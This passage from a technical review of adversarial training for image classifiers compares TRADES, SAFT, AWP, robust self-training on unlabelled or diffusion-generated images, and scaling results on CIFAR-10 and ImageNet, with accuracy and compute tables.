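| All weights | 6.55 GiB | 1.118 s | 4.86 hours | 85.04% / 41.16% |
| LoRA | 6.13 GiB | 1.629 s | 7.08 hours | 79.51% / 38.63% |
| SAFT | 5.58 GiB | 1.114 s | 4.84 hours | 82.55% / 41.61% |

SAFT uses 15% less memory because it stores lasting gradients and optimiser values only for the weights it trains. It saves no time, since every attack step and every weight update still runs through the whole network. Its training time of 4.84 hours excludes the epoch used to select the weights, which would add about 7 minutes. LoRA is 46% slower than training all the weights, even though it trains far fewer weights.

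SAFT matches full training less well on other networks. On ViT-S, a smaller transformer, its clean accuracy is 4.96 points lower and its robust accuracy 2.06 points lower than when all the weights are trained. On Swin-B, a transformer with a different attention pattern, the gaps are 4.63 and 2.72 points. Robustness is also low for the time spent. In Pan and Yao's tests, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 50.49% robust accuracy in about two hours, although they may have used different hardware. SAFT is therefore more useful to someone who already needs a large transformer than to someone who wants to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier as quickly as possible.

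SAFT limits which weights are trained and does not change the loss, so it combines easily with TRADES. On ViT-B, TRADES with SAFT reached 87.00% clean and 41.04% robust accuracy, compared with 86.24% and 41.38% when TRADES trained all the weights. The main SAFT experiments do not address whether AWP, if combined with SAFT, should perturb every weight or only those being trained. Perturbing every weight would require temporary storage for a full-size perturbation, which could cancel part of SAFT's memory saving.

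## Training on more images and on ImageNet

Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, whereas training on more images raises both. Several of the highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 since 2019 came from training with the TRADES loss on many extra images. ImageNet already has plenty of images, and the difficulty there is the amount of computation the attacks require.

### Unlabelled images

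The TRADES penalty uses no labels, but the classification term in the loss does. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) supplied labels for the extra images through robust self-training, the method that Raghunathan and colleagues later tested. An ordinary network predicts the labels, and a new network trains on the images and these pseudo-labels with the full TRADES loss.

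An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 95% of clean images correctly, so it is a good source of labels even though it has no robustness. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. To select them, they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for irrelevant pictures, kept the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each real class, and left out anything close to a test image. A WRN-28-10 trained with these pictures reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the slightly larger official TRADES network.

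They used SVHN, a house-number dataset, to measure how much robust accuracy is lost when the extra images have no true labels. SVHN includes 531,000 extra labelled images, so they could compare training on these images with pseudo-labels and with the true labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels. Adding the images with pseudo-labels therefore gave about 96% of the gain from adding them with true labels.

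Applying only a consistency penalty to the unlabelled images was 3 to 6 points worse, and it also helped little in Raghunathan and colleagues' work. One reason is that, without the classification term, a network can satisfy the penalty by giving every unlabelled image the same prediction.

With 100,000 unlabelled images, Carmon and colleagues got roughly half the gain from robust self-training that they got with 500,000. The method still helped noticeably when half of the images were irrelevant. Training on 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

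They also proved that unlabelled data can close the gap in a simple two-class problem. Each input has d values and equals yμ plus Gaussian noise, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and μ is a fixed vector. Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough for a useful clean classifier, and let

$$k = \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

When k is large, learning a robust classifier from labelled data takes about 4kn₀ examples, and no method can do it with far fewer. Self-training needs only n₀ labelled examples, plus 288kn₀ unlabelled ones. That is about 72 times as many examples in total, although the constants in proofs like this are usually loose.

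The proof also shows why wrong pseudo-labels do limited damage. The classifier's weight vector is an estimate of μ, computed by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results. A wrong label contributes −μ instead of μ. As long as most labels are right, the average is shorter but still points along μ, and the length of the weight vector does not affect a linear classifier's predictions.

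### TRADES, weight averaging and network size

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which factors mattered. The table gives their WRN-28-10 results on CIFAR-10, with and without the 500,000 extra images. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255 under two attacks from AutoAttack and a further targeted attack.

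| Training | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.85% / 50.80% | 90.93% / 58.41% |
| PGD-AT, trained at 9.6/255 | 83.60% / 51.81% | 89.39% / 58.77% |
| TRADES | 82.74% / 51.91% | 88.36% / 59.45% |
| TRADES, attack raises cross-entropy | 83.01% / 52.76% | 89.12% / 58.98% |
| MART | 80.51% / 51.93% | 90.45% / 58.25% |

TRADES has about one point more robust accuracy than PGD-AT in both columns, but 2.1 to 2.6 points less clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues conclude that TRADES with early stopping is better than PGD-AT, while Rice and colleagues hold that early stopping makes the two equal. The lead is real but small. Without extra data, simply raising PGD-AT's training limit by one fifth gives almost the same robust accuracy as TRADES and 0.86 points more clean accuracy.

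Averaging the weights during training helped about as much as TRADES did. It added 1.41 points of robust accuracy without extra images and 0.73 with them. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less.

Larger networks were more robust, and depth helped more than width. A WRN-46-15 and a WRN-28-20 both took about five hours to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15's robust accuracy was 0.96 points higher without extra data and 0.66 points higher with it.

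For their final models, Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, weight averaging, the smoother activation function SiLU and a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.20% without extra data and 65.88% with it, up from previous bests of 53.74% and 59.53%. With a network the same size as those earlier models, the gains would have been 3.12 and 3.27 points. The larger network therefore added only about 0.3 points without the extra images, but 3.1 points with them.

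The 57.20% is about one point above the 56.17% that TRADES with AWP reached on a network with a sixth as many weights. If no extra images are available, AWP is the more efficient way to reach similar accuracy.

More unlabelled images did not always help. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection of images from Tiny Images with their own classifier, and PGD-AT reached 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The images added to make the larger sets had lower classifier scores, so fewer of them are likely to show a CIFAR-10 class.

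### Fifty million generated images

A generative model can produce as many relevant images as needed. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in a series of denoising steps. For CIFAR-10, the model was trained only on CIFAR-10. It generates images of a requested class, so each image came with a label.

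They trained with the TRADES loss (β = 5), weight averaging and slightly softened labels. In the largest run, a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An epoch here still means 50,000 images, of which 20% are real, so the full run used each real image about 400 times and each generated image 1.6 times on average.

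A series of shorter runs shows what the generated images do. These are WRN-28-10 networks after 400 epochs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Clean, best epoch | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
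| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by 9 points without generated images, but no longer occurs with 500,000 of them. AWP was designed mainly to solve this problem, so its disappearance is consistent with the small gain AWP brought to robust self-training. Wang and colleagues did not include AWP in their recipe, so its benefit alongside millions of generated images is unknown, though probably small.

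Increasing the number of generated images from 1 million to 50 million helps little in 400 epochs, because training is too short for the network to benefit from the extra images. With 20 million images, robust accuracy was 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs produced a worse network than training for 400.

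Robust accuracy depends on the quality of the generated images, which is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower FID is better. Increasing the number of denoising steps from five to twenty reduced the FID from 35.5 to 1.8 and raised robust accuracy from 57.78% to 63.35%.

Extra data also changes the best β. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues measured 92.46% clean and 62.32% robust accuracy at β = 2, 91.83% and 63.03% at β = 3, 91.12% and 63.35% at β = 5, and 90.25% and 63.19% at β = 8. Five repeated runs at β = 5 had a standard deviation of 0.12 points in robust accuracy, so raising β above 5 lowers clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. β = 3 is a reasonable choice when clean accuracy matters, since its clean accuracy is 0.71 points higher than at β = 5 and its robust accuracy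 only 0.32 points lower.

On Tiny ImageNet, the benefit of generated images depended heavily on the generator's training data. A WRN-28-10 trained without generated images had 51.56% clean and 21.56% robust accuracy at 8/255. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised these to 53.62% and 23.40%. With a generator trained on the full ImageNet, they were 65.19% and 31.30%. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator was trained on many more images of the same classes, which probably account for most of the gain.

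### What more compute buys

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, kept this recipe, including TRADES with β = 5 and ten attack steps, and varied the size of the network and the number of images. They fitted the test loss under attack with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

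N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images processed, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E depend on the FID of the generated images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), compared with the usual 6 × N × D for language models, because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image and the attack steps add computation.

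According to the formula, when the images are good, N and D should increase at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the network should be about three times as large and the number of images a little over three times as large. By this standard, the 2023 WRN-70-16 was too large for the compute used to train it. A WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights was trained with the same compute on more images. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher, and it takes less than a third of the compute to run.

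The next table puts the main results side by side. The compute figures come from the formula, and robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Source | Network | Weights | Images processed | FLOPs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 120 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 92.44% | 67.31% |
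| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | about 365 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Each step increases compute by a factor of six or seven. Robust accuracy rises by about 1.5 points per doubling of compute in the first step and by about 0.8 in the last, from the WRN-82-8 to the WRN-94-16.

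Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate the fit and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect generated images. They put human performance at about the same level and estimate that a network would need 10³⁰ FLOPs to match it, roughly 700 million times the compute of their best run. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated so far beyond the data, but it is a good argument against relying on scale alone.

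The human figure comes from a small test in which three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%. The attack was aimed at the network, so people might do worse against one aimed at them. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attacked picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. Without those, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

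For 39% of the invalid images, or nearly 3% of the test set, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. This weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, at least when the attack has to defeat a very robust network.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added a term to the TRADES loss that pulls the classifier's internal features on an attacked image towards a diffusion model's features for the original. This increases training time by about 4% on CIFAR. Without generated images, a WRN-34-10 reached 89.18% clean and 57.71% robust accuracy, 3.8 and 1.5 points above the published result for TRADES with AWP. With 50 million generated images, a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy.

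That clean accuracy is almost the same as the 95.29% of the ordinary WRN-34-10 in the original TRADES experiments. The trade-off remains, because ordinary training with the same transformer and images would also give higher clean accuracy, but in practice the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now far smaller than the ten points of 2019.

### How much bigger ImageNet is

ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each has 49 times as many pixels, so an epoch covers about 1,250 times as many pixels. If the time per pixel stayed the same, one ImageNet epoch of ten-step TRADES, with its twelve passes, would take as long as about 15,000 epochs of ordinary CIFAR-10 training.

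Computation per image doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pixels, because a standard ImageNet ResNet reduces height and width by a factor of four in its first layers, which the CIFAR version does not do. The later layers therefore process only about three times as many positions per image as on CIFAR-10. Since ImageNet also has about 26 times as many training images, an epoch takes about 80 times as much computation.

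Transformers further narrow the gap in computation per image. ViT-B/16 uses slightly less computation on a 224-by-224 photograph than ViT-B/2 uses on a CIFAR image, because it cuts the photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, while ViT-B/2 cuts the CIFAR image into 256 patches of 2 by 2.

ImageNet training also saves compute by using fewer attack steps. Huang and colleagues used ten steps on CIFAR and three on ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. On four H100 graphics cards, an epoch took around 2 minutes on CIFAR and 20 minutes on ImageNet. A 100-epoch ImageNet run therefore needs about 133 GPU-hours, and a 2,000-epoch CIFAR-10 run needs about 267. The most robust CIFAR models now take more compute to train than a robust ImageNet model that starts from good pre-trained weights.

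### TRADES from Tiny ImageNet to ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that TRADES scales to large datasets, citing Tiny ImageNet as evidence. Their entry to the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used that dataset, was based on TRADES. It came first out of about 2,000 submissions, and the average perturbation needed to fool it was 11.41% larger in ℓ2 norm than for the runner-up.

Winning the contest was good evidence that TRADES was competitive at the time, but weaker evidence about how well it scales. An epoch of Tiny ImageNet covers eight times as many pixels as an epoch of CIFAR-10, and an epoch of ImageNet covers nearly 160 times as many as one of Tiny ImageNet. The contest also compared whole entries, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the TRADES loss. In the RAAT paper's later comparison, TRADES and PGD-AT had almost the same robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

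TRADES has since been used on the full ImageNet, and by 2026 Huang and colleagues called three-step TRADES with β = 10 "common" there. They started from networks pretrained with DINOv3, which learns general visual features without labels, and trained all the weights for 100 epochs. The table gives clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. "Alignment" is the term they added, and there are 4 million generated images.

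| Training | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 71.91% / 49.40% | 73.75% / 51.62% |
| with alignment | 74.53% / 51.77% | 76.23% / 52.95% |
| with generated images | 74.40% / 54.34% | 74.67% / 54.88% |
| with both | 76.30% / 56.42% | 76.86% / 55.53% |

Even with ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, adding generated images raised robust accuracy by 4.94 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.26 points for ViT-B/16. But it lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training, from 53.26% to 50.75%.

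Huang and colleagues use TRADES in every row of their table, so the results show what alignment and generated images add, not that TRADES is better than PGD-AT on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists another adversarially trained ViT-B/16 with 74.7% clean and 49.7% AutoAttack accuracy after 300 epochs. The plain TRADES network above is 1.9 points more robust and 1.0 point less accurate on clean images after a third as many epochs, but it had the benefit of DINOv3.

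The choice of pre-training data can matter a lot. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks combinations of network, pre-training and loss. ConvNeXt-B with TRADES ranks first when pre-trained on the larger, 22,000-class version of ImageNet, and tenth when pre-trained on the ordinary version.

The smaller perturbation limit may explain why β is 10 here, when 5 or 6 is usual on CIFAR. For small changes to the image, the KL penalty grows with the square of the perturbation, so halving ε divides it by about four. By that rough calculation, the penalty multiplied by β is smaller with β = 10 at 4/255 than with β = 5 at 8/255. A β copied from CIFAR would probably be too low at 4/255. PGD-AT avoids this problem because it has no such setting.

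### AWP on ImageNet-100

The direct evidence on AWP at ImageNet resolution comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained a WRN-28-4 on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes for 200 epochs, with two attack steps and ε = 4/255. They ran each method with three seeds but did not include TRADES.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 75.86 ± 0.31% | 49.31 ± 0.34% | 44.81 ± 0.25% |
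| AWP | 73.02 ± 1.90% | 49.09 ± 0.79% | 43.21 ± 1.21% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 73.53 ± 0.42% | 50.81 ± 0.30% | 45.36 ± 0.57% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 71.24 ± 0.12% | 50.61 ± 0.57% | 45.57 ± 0.69% |

On ImageNet-100, AWP is 2.84 points worse than PGD-AT on clean images and 1.60 points worse under AutoAttack. The same group found that AWP improved robust accuracy every time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The AWP runs on ImageNet-100 varied a lot, and with three seeds the 1.60-point gap could be due to chance. Even so, the result more or less rules out a gain with these settings as large as the one seen on CIFAR.

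The settings may partly explain this result. Ye and colleagues used γ = 0.01 on every dataset, twice the usual starting value, and a WRN-28-4 has only about 6 million weights. A network that struggles to fit its training images gains little from a method that makes fitting them harder. But neither setting is a full explanation, because the same γ and the same network worked on CIFAR-100. ExGrad, which uses AWP's gradient as one of three ingredients, scored slightly higher than PGD-AT under AutoAttack, but the difference was about as large as the variation between ExGrad's runs.

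Training time is a better reason to skip AWP on ImageNet than to skip TRADES. With three attack steps, TRADES needs five passes where PGD-AT needs four. Adding AWP to TRADES would raise the total to seven, a 40% increase. AWP's overhead may also be larger in practice than the 8% reported in the AWP paper. Ye and colleagues timed PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at 44.2 seconds per epoch without AWP and 52.5 with it, an increase of 19% even with a ten-step attack.

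Tuning β and γ multiplies the compute needed. An eight-run search takes less than a day for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but would take about 1,500 H100-hours at the speed Huang and colleagues report. Few groups will use that much compute on a method whose gain at this scale is uncertain, although measuring the gain requires the search.

There is still a case for trying AWP on ImageNet, because Rice and colleagues found far worse robust overfitting there than on CIFAR, and AWP could reduce it. Early stopping already removes much of this overfitting without extra training, and generated images may remove more. Training with PGD-AT and TRADES on the full ImageNet, each with and without AWP, would settle the matter if all runs used the same starting weights, β and γ were chosen on held-out images, and the final models were tested with AutoAttack. With three seeds and 100 epochs per run, this would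 take twelve runs and about 1,700 H100-hours after tuning.
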